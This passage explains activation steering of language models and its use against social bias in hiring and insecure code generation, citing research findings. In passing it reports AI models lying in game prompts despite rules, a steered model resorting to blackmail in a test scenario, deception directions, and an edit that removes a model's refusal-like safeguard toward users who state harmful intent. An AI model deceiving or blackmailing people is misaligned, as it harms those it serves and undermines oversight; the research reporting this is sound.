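Any such search covers only part of what a model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test where the true features were known, and SAEs recovered 9% of them. The figure may not apply to a real language model.

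Sam Marks, who has worked on using SAE features to remove bias from classifiers, objected to the Google DeepMind team's conclusion on different grounds. He argued that even an SAE that split activations into perfectly understandable features might not yield better probes. He thinks only about 35% of the value of interpretability comes from finding unsuspected problems, and more comes from cases where people know what the problem is but can't collect data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the available data, no labelled set separates them, but a person can read the feature labels and remove the features about gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also works well on this task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than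 he had thought, but maintains that the method could still help where no such shortcut exists.

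## Changing behaviour by turning a feature up or down

Marks suggests that a person could read the feature labels and remove the features about gender, which would involve steering the model as well as interpreting it. The several ways to edit an activation differ in how much else they change.

### The operations

The simplest operation is addition. At a chosen layer, one adds a fixed multiple of the direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the activation $\mathbf{x}$:

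$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

A positive $\alpha$ turns the concept up and a negative one turns it down. The change is the same at every token, whether or not the concept is present there.

Clamping, which Templeton and colleagues used, holds feature $i$ at a chosen strength $k$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the procedure as equations. The decoder only adds things up, so everything the edit leaves alone cancels out, and the equations reduce to

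$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(k - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping is therefore addition by an amount that varies from token to token. Where the feature is already at strength $k$, nothing changes.

Projection removes a direction altogether. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, then

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

The same idea lies behind attempts to remove race and gender from hiring decisions, which the next section covers.

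Conditional steering makes an edit only where some other feature $j$ is stronger than a threshold $t$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \begin{cases}\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i & \text{if } f_j(\mathbf{x}) > t\\ \mathbf{x} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An invented example with two-number activations shows how the operations differ. Suppose a gender feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and an age feature has the direction (1, 0). On the token "she" the activation is (2, 1), so the gender reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and the age reading is 2. On the token "loan" the activation is (4, −3), so the gender reading is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 and the age reading is 4. Adding 3 times the gender direction to the activation on "she" gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4).

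| Edit to the gender feature | "she" | "loan" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1): gender 2, age 2 | (4, −3): gender 0, age 4 |
| Add 3 | (3.8, 3.4): gender 5, age 3.8 | (5.8, −0.6): gender 3, age 5.8 |
| Clamp to 5 | (3.8, 3.4): gender 5, age 3.8 | (7, 1): gender 5, age 7 |
| Project out | (0.8, −0.6): gender 0, age 0.8 | (4, −3): gender 0, age 4 |
| Add 3 where age exceeds 3 | (2, 1): gender 2, age 2 | (5.8, −0.6): gender 3, age 5.8 |

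Editing the gender feature also changes the age reading. Multiplying the two directions position by position and adding the results gives 0.6, so adding 3 units of gender also adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to age. In a real model, most pairs of directions are much closer to perpendicular, so the shift in any one feature is smaller. But an edit shifts thousands of features at once, and the later layers calculate with all of them. Nobody can work out the total effect on the output from the geometry, so it has to be measured.

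Turning a feature down by addition can also push its strength below zero, which never happens naturally in an SAE. Subtracting 3 units of gender from "loan", for example, would give a reading of −3. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) warns that addition may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. It lists projection, conditional steering and rescaling an already active feature as untried alternatives.

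### Anthropic's test of 29 features

That study came out in October 2024, five months after "Scaling Monosemanticity", and was meant to replace before-and-after pairs with measurements. The team chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. They steered the model by adding each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary.

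The team then gave each steered version of the model a set of multiple-choice tests. Two measured capability: MMLU (general knowledge in many subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical research). BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, measured nine kinds of social bias by checking whether answers about people from different groups follow stereotypes. The last set of questions, written by a language model, covered opinions on abortion and immigration. The team sampled ten answers to each question, which left some noise in the results.

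The model remained capable between −5 and 5, but its capability fell sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. To the team's surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features.

Within that range, steering did change the bias scores. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, which matches the nurse example. A company that turned the feature up hoping for a fairer model would have got a more biased one. Anthropic's explanation is that the labels describe the texts on which a feature is active, not the direction in which it will change the answers. The same movement raised the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age.

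Setting a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 worked better, lowering the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, with larger drops for age (17%) and disability (7%). Accuracy on the benchmark held steady. A "neutrality and impartiality" feature also lowered bias in all nine categories, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy. The features that reduced bias most had labels that don't mention bias, so a search for "gender" or "discrimination" would have missed them.

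The political questions gave the largest effects. Turning up an anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. These figures appear to be percentage points, since Anthropic also describes a fall from 25% to near zero as a decrease of 25%. But the anti-abortion feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%. Even a feature for political neutrality raised anti-immigration answers by 24%. If a company had used that feature to make a product look impartial, some customers would have noticed the product giving more anti-immigration answers.

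These figures cover 29 features out of millions, in one model, on multiple-choice questions. The steering applied to the user's question as well as the model's answer, so part of the effect may come from the model misreading the question. Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone deploying a steered model would need to evaluate it carefully first.

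In a small side experiment on the abortion and immigration questions, the team used prompts instead of steering. Prompting produced the intended changes about as well as steering did, with comparable side effects. This may be the study's most important result for a company, because prompting requires neither a dictionary nor access to the activations.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

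Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the comparison on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts from the labels of public SAE features for two small Gemma models, and each method had to make the model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($a$), for following the instruction ($b$) and for fluency ($c$). The team combined the three with a harmonic mean:

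$$S = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore gets 0 if it ignores the question.

| Method | How it works | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns an edit to the activations | 0.741 |
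| LoRA | Fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A direction trained to detect and steer at once | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | The direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 |
| Probe | The direction a trained classifier uses | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues gave the steering methods an advantage over prompting by tuning them. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on half of the test instructions and scored the best one on the other half, but they gave prompting a single attempt. Prompting's score also rose the most with model size, from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model. With every steering method, increasing the strength made the model worse at following instructions.

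The same directions were far better at detecting concepts than at steering the model. The probe detected whether a concept was present in a text with an average AUROC of 0.940, but ranked near the bottom for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A company therefore can't assume that the direction it uses to detect a behaviour will also change that behaviour.

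AxBench is a somewhat unfair test of steering for safety because it tests putting a topic into an answer, which instructions do well. A company more often wants to keep something out of an answer, and an instruction may not achieve that. The *Secret Hitler* prompts included a law against lying, and the models lied anyway. AxBench's concepts also came from automatic labels, many of them shallow, so part of the SAE's low score reflects bad labelling.

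Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much the labels matter. They matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. A feature that is active on posts tagged "baseball", for example, gets that label. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the strength separately for each. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA result in AxBench. Steering still scored lower than prompting, which also improved with the clearer labels.

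This is only a partial defence of SAE steering. The method starts with features that match a tag well, but a company starts with a behaviour it wants to change, and there may be no good feature for it. The tags also describe topics rather than behaviours. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

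### Finding the feature that does the work

An accurately labelled feature can still have no influence on a particular answer. In an informal Anthropic note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both seemed to be about green and were both active when they asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other didn't change it, because that feature fed later features that deal with hex codes, the strings that stand for colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

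Goel and colleagues also tested whether such connections help predict which feature will steer the model. For each of the ten groups of lookalike features described earlier, they had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rank the candidates. They scored the rank of the right feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the texts on which each feature is most active, the usual basis for a label, Opus ranked the right feature at 0.457 on average, hardly better than chance. When they added each feature's connections to later features and the output words it promotes, the average fell to 0.355. This improvement rests on only ten groups, and finding the right feature would still take a lot of trial and error.

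The same approach singled out one of several features related to desperation, because only that one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it. Turning up that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario. This kind of steering is suited to audits.

When researchers do find the right feature, suppressing it can work very well. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Yet in about 93% of cases, a feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. Many of the wrong answers would probably count as knowing falsehoods under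 the FAR.AI definition, since the model answered correctly without the pressure.

The team traced the errors to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Some heads normally pick up the correct option and pass it on. When the harmful statement was present, a feature the team calls "refuse and redirect" interacted with features that detect harm, and these heads often picked up the wrong option instead. Turning down that feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Turning down a harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't reliably help, although turning it up on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. So even after mapping the mechanism, the team couldn't assume that suppressing any feature involved in it would work.

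This is good evidence that steering can suppress one kind of false answer, but those false answers were a safeguard. After the edit, the model gives correct answers to people who have said they mean harm. The researchers found signs of the same mechanism when the model declines to diagnose a user's symptoms or write a fake invoice, but didn't measure how the edit affects those refusals. A company that shipped the edit might fix the false answers but also weaken the model's other refusals.

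### Directions for traits and for dishonesty

Much of the steering work since 2024 builds a direction for a chosen behaviour from examples instead of using a dictionary. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, do this for character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training methods, the process needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It builds the direction as a difference in means and selects the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Steering with a negative multiple of the vector suppresses the trait, and the same vector can be used to monitor for it.

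Companies can also use persona vectors during training. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on sales conversations that are full of flattery. If it adds the flattery vector to the activations during training, the model can fit the conversations without changing its weights to become more flattering. The company then leaves the vector out when it deploys the model, which in principle removes most of the flattery. Because customers never use a steered model, this method avoids some of the damage that steering does at run time, but the company still has to test what the model learned.

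In *Aggregate and conquer* (published in *Science* in 2026 as "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models"), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) learn a separate vector for every layer from as few as 64 labelled prompts, then add all the vectors at once. They train a more flexible classifier than earlier methods, which assume that a simple weighted sum separates the examples, and extract the directions that most affect its predictions. They can also combine concepts by adding the vectors for each. For example, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards both dishonesty and Shakespearean English produced dishonest answers in Shakespearean style.

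To steer against deception, researchers would subtract a multiple of the dishonesty vector from the model's activations. But the fact that adding the vector makes a model lie isn't evidence that subtracting it prevents lies the model would otherwise tell. To test that, they would need to find prompts on which the unsteered model lies, count the lies with and without steering, and check that the answers are still useful.

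*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test, because it steers in both directions. Its prompts give the model a secret key, and an answer counts as deceptive if it doesn't reveal the key. The experiment adds or subtracts five times a feature's own strength, so a strength of 2 becomes 12 or −8. Any feature that flipped an answer went on a list of 112 deception features. Selecting features by their effect is a clear advance on searching labels for the word "deception", but the list mixes features that made the model reveal the key with features that made it withhold the key. Withholding a key may also be discretion rather than deception, so steering a customer service bot away from it might make the bot reveal passwords.

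### Steering towards secure code

Suppression is better tested on code, because a scanner can count many of the flaws. In the 2024 demonstration, turning a feature up produced a buffer overflow, but that doesn't show that turning it down prevents bugs. In 2026, several teams tested turning features down.

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) worked with six open models of 7 to 16 billion parameters. They built a security direction from pairs of vulnerable and corrected programs, and 50 pairs were enough for the direction to stabilise. Their measurements suggest that models often internally represent a security flaw as a flaw while writing it, so steering has a representation to act on. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to write code to store a customer's order in a database. When steered towards vulnerable code, it inserted the customer's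 text straight into the database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands, but when steered towards secure code, it passed the text separately, which is safe.

Wendlinger and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several secure-code benchmarks. But when the model had to choose between a secure and an insecure version of a program, they could push it towards the insecure one more easily. This is a reason not to assume that a company can prevent a behaviour because it can amplify that behaviour.

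*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison with other methods. Yan and Yao collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs written by Llama 3.1 8B, covering five kinds of weakness. They then ranked the model's attention heads by how well a probe could use each head's output to distinguish safe code from vulnerable code, and separately by how much switching the head off changed the model's preference for the safe version. The two rankings were unrelated. For every weakness, the most influential head ranked outside the probe's top 60. As in AxBench, the signal was easiest to detect in a different place from where changing it worked best.

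Steering the influential heads towards safe code lowered the share of vulnerable programs for most weaknesses, but often the programs stopped working. For code injection, where an attacker gets the program to run code of their choosing, the share of working programs fell from 25.5% to 9.8%. So Yan and Yao added a second direction, the average difference between safe programs that work and safe programs that don't:

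$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha_s\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma} + \alpha_c\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{correct}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the output of an attention head, and dividing by $\sigma$, its usual spread, puts the strengths $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ in units of standard deviations. Each term applies only at the heads that most influence its goal. The table below compares this method, called DuoSteer, with a prompt listing the pitfalls to avoid and with fine-tuning on 5,000 safe, working programs. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of programs that a code scanner flagged as vulnerable, and the second is the percentage that another model judged to work.

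| Weakness | No change | Prompting | Fine-tuning | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (reaching files that should be off limits) | 32.9 / 72.9 | 21.4 / 51.4 | 25.7 / 52.9 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page) | 54.9 / 90.2 | 15.7 / 86.3 | 70.6 / 72.5 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 25.5 / 13.7 | 47.1 / 2.0 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Failing to check a security certificate | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 33.3 | 19.6 / 51.0 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
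| Unsafe deserialization (loading stored data that can run code) | 64.7 / 58.8 | 11.8 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 45.1 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

Averaged over the five weaknesses, prompting cut vulnerable code from 42% to 17%, and DuoSteer cut it to 16%. But 65% of programs worked with DuoSteer, compared with 40% with prompting and 58% with neither. (Yan and Yao's abstract gives the average reduction in vulnerabilities as 26.9%, but the figures in the table average 26.1 points. Counting the rise for certificates as a fall gives the larger number.) Steering beat prompting here, though it did not in AxBench. One likely reason is that a small model given a list of pitfalls may still be unable to write working code that avoids them.

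The gains are uneven, though. On path traversal, DuoSteer barely reduced the flaws and broke more programs, so the unsteered model was the better choice. Yan and Yao also chose the steering strengths for the table on the same questions they used for scoring, so the table shows the method at its best. When they chose settings on separate examples, steering still improved on the unsteered model for four of the five weaknesses. Each weakness had only 51 to 70 questions, and the combined gain in safety and correctness was clearly statistically significant for three. The method also improved that combined score for all five on a second small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B.

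Yan and Yao tested only short, self-contained Python functions, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that prompting becomes more effective as models grow, so steering's advantage may shrink in the larger models that companies sell. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (October 2026) lists adverse effects as a remaining problem and says it is unclear whether a direction learned from one kind of vulnerability helps with another. If it doesn't, a company would need examples and tests for each weakness it wants to fix. It would also need to guard the direction, because Yan and Yao point out that reversing its sign could make the model write more vulnerable code.

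### Steering, prompting, fine-tuning or filtering

Many companies can't steer the models they use, because the usual paid interfaces to closed models don't allow it. These companies are limited to prompts, output filters, and whatever fine-tuning the provider offers. Model developers can use steering, as can companies that run an open model themselves.

Prompting is the sensible first attempt because it is easy to try and to undo. It suits behaviours that the model can already produce when asked, such as mentioning a fee or keeping to a neutral tone. But a company has to measure more than the target behaviour. In the code results on deserialization, the prompt removed most of the flaws and also most of the working programs.

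Fine-tuning makes a lasting change and requires nothing extra when the model runs, but it can have unwanted side effects. For example, training on safe programs raised the rate of cross-site scripting from 54.9% to 70.6%. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) describes a method between fine-tuning and steering. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on secure code and another on vulnerable code, then subtracts the original weights from each to get two directions in weight space. The developer uses these directions to edit the weights once, and the model then runs as usual. This is simpler to deploy than steering, but the developer can't adjust the strength for each request.

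An output filter checks what the model produces without changing the model. It's the best option when a reliable check exists. The scanner that Yan and Yao used to score their programs could run inside a product and hold back flagged code, or return it to the model for repair, as some existing systems do. A filter has much less evidence to check when a chatbot lies about something that isn't in the conversation, or treats men and women differently across many separate replies. Internal methods have more potential in those cases, but there is also less evidence that steering works there.

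Steering therefore has a fairly narrow role, and makes most sense for a company that controls the model's weights, can collect matched examples of the behaviour, and has found that prompts and filters fall short. Conditional steering may reduce side effects by leaving most requests untouched, but it depends on a detector that recognises which requests to steer. Steering also needs upkeep, because a direction is specific to one model's activations and, as Beaglehole and colleagues note, the right strength varies with the model and the concept. When the company moves to a new model, it can carry over its prompts, training examples and code scanner, but it has to find the direction, layer and strength again and repeat the tests for off-target effects.

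## Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Screening job applicants fits that narrow role fairly well. A company can run an open model, create matched examples by changing the name on a CV, and count how many applicants from each group the model would invite to interview. There is also evidence that prompts don't reduce bias enough.

### Measuring bias with matched CVs

A matched-CV test compares applications that are identical except for a cue to the applicant's race or gender, usually the name. Economists first used it on human employers. In an American field experiment published in 2004, CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than the same CVs with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) notes that the gap was only about 3.2 percentage points, because few CVs of either kind got a callback. A company should look at both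 the ratio and the difference, because this result looks much larger as a ratio.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 real CVs, each in four versions with a White or Black, male or female name. In one run, Google's open model Gemma-3 12B accepted 96 of the 222 applications with White names and 124 of the 222 with Black names:

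$$\text{difference} = \frac{96}{222} - \frac{124}{222} = 43.24\% - 55.86\% \approx -12.6 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{96}{124} \approx 0.77$$

In the same run it accepted 106 male and 114 female applications, a difference of −3.6 points and a ratio of 0.93.

Some of a gap may be luck. Pairs in which both applications get the same decision can't show which name the model prefers, so McNemar's test counts only the others. Let $n_W$ be the number of pairs in which only the White-named application succeeds, and $n_B$ the number in which only the Black-named one does:

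$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_W - n_B| - 1)^2}{n_W + n_B}$$

Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, 24,024 pairs and found that $n_W$ was 953 and $n_B$ was 443. The gap was 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. The statistic is about 186; if names made no difference, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which ties and a bias toward a certain position in the list had effects about as large as the demographic ones. Judging applications one at a time removes the effect of order, but the wording of the prompt can still affect the decision.

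### Why the anti-bias instructions failed

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias from a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One explicitly ruled out both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups. With simple prompts, these instructions brought the average gaps close to zero.

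The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. When the prompts used Meta's description, three closed models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The models also tended to favour women, usually by a smaller margin. Asking the models to give reasons before deciding mostly removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

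The models still favoured Black applicants by about the same margin after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's page, which might have explained the gap. The gap also appeared when the prompt used a description of Palantir, though that text mentions a wide range of backgrounds too.

Differences in acceptance rates may explain part of this. With Meta's description, Gemini accepted 49% of applications and the racial gap averaged 8 points. When it had to give reasons, it accepted 87% and the gap almost disappeared. With the top-10% rule added, it accepted 47% and the gap was 7 points. A slight preference changes the decision only for applicants near the borderline, and there are few of those when a model accepts nearly everyone. So the model may already have had a preference that the simple tests didn't reveal.

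The models' stated reasons didn't reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic cues changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For example, it judged a military IT specialist called Tamika Williams worth interviewing because her skills would transfer, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly because of his military background.

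### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They took the race and gender directions from a separate set of short, invented decision scenarios, using the difference-in-means method. Let $\mathbf{m}_+$ and $\mathbf{m}_-$ be the average activations for two groups, such as White and Black applicants. The direction $\mathbf{u}$ is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{u}} = \frac{\mathbf{m}_+ - \mathbf{m}_-}{\boldsymbol{\sigma} + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathbf{u} = \frac{\tilde{\mathbf{u}}}{\|\tilde{\mathbf{u}}\|}$$

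Dividing each position by its usual spread $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ keeps a few very large numbers from dominating the direction, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This calculation doesn't use an SAE or feature label.

Projecting the direction out, as described earlier, would set every reading to zero. But zero isn't necessarily neutral. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations can lie far from zero, so projection may push the model into a state it never normally reaches. In one of their models, it produced gibberish. Their alternative, affine concept editing, moves the reading to a chosen reference point instead. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint between the two groups:

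$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{m}_+\cdot\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{m}_-\cdot\mathbf{u}\right), \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Suppose the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, and the average reading is 4 for men and 6 for women, so $b$ is 5. An activation of (3.5, 5.5) has a reading of 6.5. The edit subtracts 1.5 times the direction, which gives (2.6, 4.3), with a reading of 5. Projection would give (−0.4, 0.3), with a reading of 0, far from either group's average. Steering by addition, which Anthropic used in its bias tests, would shift everyone's reading by the same amount, so the gap between men and women would stay the same.

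Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer. The table gives the percentages of White and Black applicants accepted, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. The realistic prompts use Meta's description. MMLU is the general knowledge test.

| Model | Simple prompt (White / Black) | Realistic prompt | Realistic prompt with edit | MMLU before and after edit |
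|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.0 / 95.4 | 78.5 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 79.1 | 75.7 → 75.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.5 / 93.0 | 81.2 / 85.1 | 86.5 / 86.9 | 77.3 → 76.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86.0 / 85.3 | 48.3 / 58.6 | 66.9 / 67.1 | 73.2 → 69.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85.9 / 87.9 | 33.9 / 45.5 | 33.2 / 32.7 | 79.9 → 79.8 |

The edit brought the average racial gap below 1 point in all four models. It also worked with a description of General Motors and the top-10% rule. The directions came from texts quite unlike these CVs, so these results are much stronger evidence than a test on similar texts would have been.

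But a company would use one prompt, and an average over four can hide gaps in opposite directions. With the edit, Gemma-3 12B's gender gap averaged 0.7 points in favour of women, but across the four prompts it ranged from 5.4 points in favour of women to 3.2 in favour of men. Some of this variation is probably noise, since there were only 222 applications per group, so a company would need a larger test of the exact prompt it plans to use.

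The edit also changed the share of applicants the models accepted. Mistral closed the gap by accepting far fewer Black applicants, while its rate for White applicants barely changed. Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes primarily to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain why Gemma's new rate is higher than its previous rate for either race. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

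Neither the gap nor MMLU shows whether the model still picks good candidates. A model that accepted people at random would have no gap on average. So a company would also need to check that the edited model still prefers stronger CVs, for example by comparing its choices with those of experienced recruiters.

### Proxies

Blanking out names is a simpler remedy and may deal with much of the problem. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested Japanese CVs, and a comparison using a privacy filter indicated that the name carried most of the gender information. But other details can serve as proxies that indicate an applicant's race or gender without stating it.

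To test whether models infer race from a college, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory are predominantly White. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each accepted the Howard and Morehouse versions about 7.6 percentage points more often. After the edit, they accepted the Georgetown and Emory versions more often, by 2.1 and 1.0 points respectively. The models had probably inferred race from the college. The colleges also differ in prestige, but the edit used directions learned from names, so it wouldn't be expected to remove an effect of prestige.

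Other proxies may work without any such inference. Suppose a model marks down every applicant who has taken two years off work. If more women than men have taken time off to raise children, more women will lose out, even if the model doesn't represent anyone's gender. Setting the gender reading to neutral won't help, because the model is reacting to the employment gap. A matched-CV test won't detect the problem either, because both versions of the CV have the same gap. To find it, the company has to compare men's and women's outcomes among real applicants and ask whether the criterion is necessary for the job.

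Both routes can operate at once. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* that models trained to follow instructions penalise missing work experience more heavily when the applicant is a woman, Black or disabled. A gender edit might remove the extra penalty for women, but it would leave the penalty that applies to all applicants with missing experience. Karvonen and Marks didn't test employment gaps.

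Language can be a proxy too. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had one model suggest details that might sway a decision, then varied those details in the inputs to seven others. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, Spanish ability, English proficiency and formal writing affected decisions without the models giving them as reasons. The researchers use "bias" only to mean that a factor shifts decisions. Spanish may be a fair criterion for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, so someone has to decide which effects to remove.

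Bias can also enter before the screening model sees the CV. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines systems in which a model first summarizes each CV, and the tone of the summary varies with the applicant's name. Editing only the model that makes the final decision wouldn't restore what an unfair summary left out.

### Equal treatment and equal selection rates

In a matched-CV test, equal selection rates are the right aim because the applicants have the same qualifications. Among real applicants, qualifications can differ between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 60 of the men and 40 of the women hold. A model that accepts exactly the licence holders applies the same rule to everyone, but its selection ratio is 0.67 (40% divided by 60%). To accept 50 of each, it would have to reject ten men with licences and accept ten women without them. A low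 ratio is therefore a reason to examine the criteria and how the company recruits, but it doesn't prove that the model uses gender.

The matched test is less suited to disability. Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that the models trained to follow instructions selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates. Setting a disability direction to neutral might close that gap. The researchers note, however, that American disability law stresses reasonable accommodation, not just identical treatment. A model that ignored an applicant's disability could also ignore the need for a different interview format.

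### Results on other models and tasks

Most of the 2026 evidence shows bias in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks found, though the size varies. Wang and colleagues found that instruction-trained models selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant made both advantages about five times as large. Arcuschin and colleagues reused Karvonen and Marks's CVs and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black applicants. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, every model released since 2024 had either no significant racial gap or one of up to 3 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

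A company using that model would have to repeat the test with its own job descriptions and selection rules before concluding that it has nothing to fix. Gao and colleagues' prompt contained little about the job beyond the firm, title and location, much like the simple prompts that gave misleading results in 2025.

Researchers agree less on whether editing works. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two small models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. They searched for a subspace (a set of many directions, rather than one) that represented race, and replaced each applicant's values there with the average. On Gemma 2B, this reduced measured racial bias by 58% for university admissions and 38% for hiring. But when they presented the same applicant details as a bulleted list, the edit made the model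 reject almost everyone. Removing the subspace completely had the same effect in the hiring task. These models favoured White or Asian applicants over Black ones, so a company can't assume which groups its model favours.

It isn't clear why one edit transferred to new prompts and the other didn't, because the two studies used different models, located race information differently and edited different layers. Nguyen and Tan edited a single layer at the last token, which may have left race information at other layers or tokens. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) found that switching off neurons linked to bias in small models had erratic effects, sometimes reversing the bias as more neurons were switched off.

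Changing a model's representation of gender also doesn't guarantee equal results. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits on systems that predict people's professions. The edits changed the gender that a classifier predicted from the activations in over 99% of cases, but the rate of correct profession predictions still differed between men and women by roughly 10 percentage points.

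Conversely, a model can treat applicants equally while its activations still differ by race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Approval rates were equal, but the activations for Black and White names grew further apart through most of the layers. Adding 5 to 40 times that difference in the middle layers could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. This shows that race information can change decisions when amplified, but doesn't establish that it affects ordinary applications. They also looked for SAE features that accounted for the difference but couldn't isolate any.

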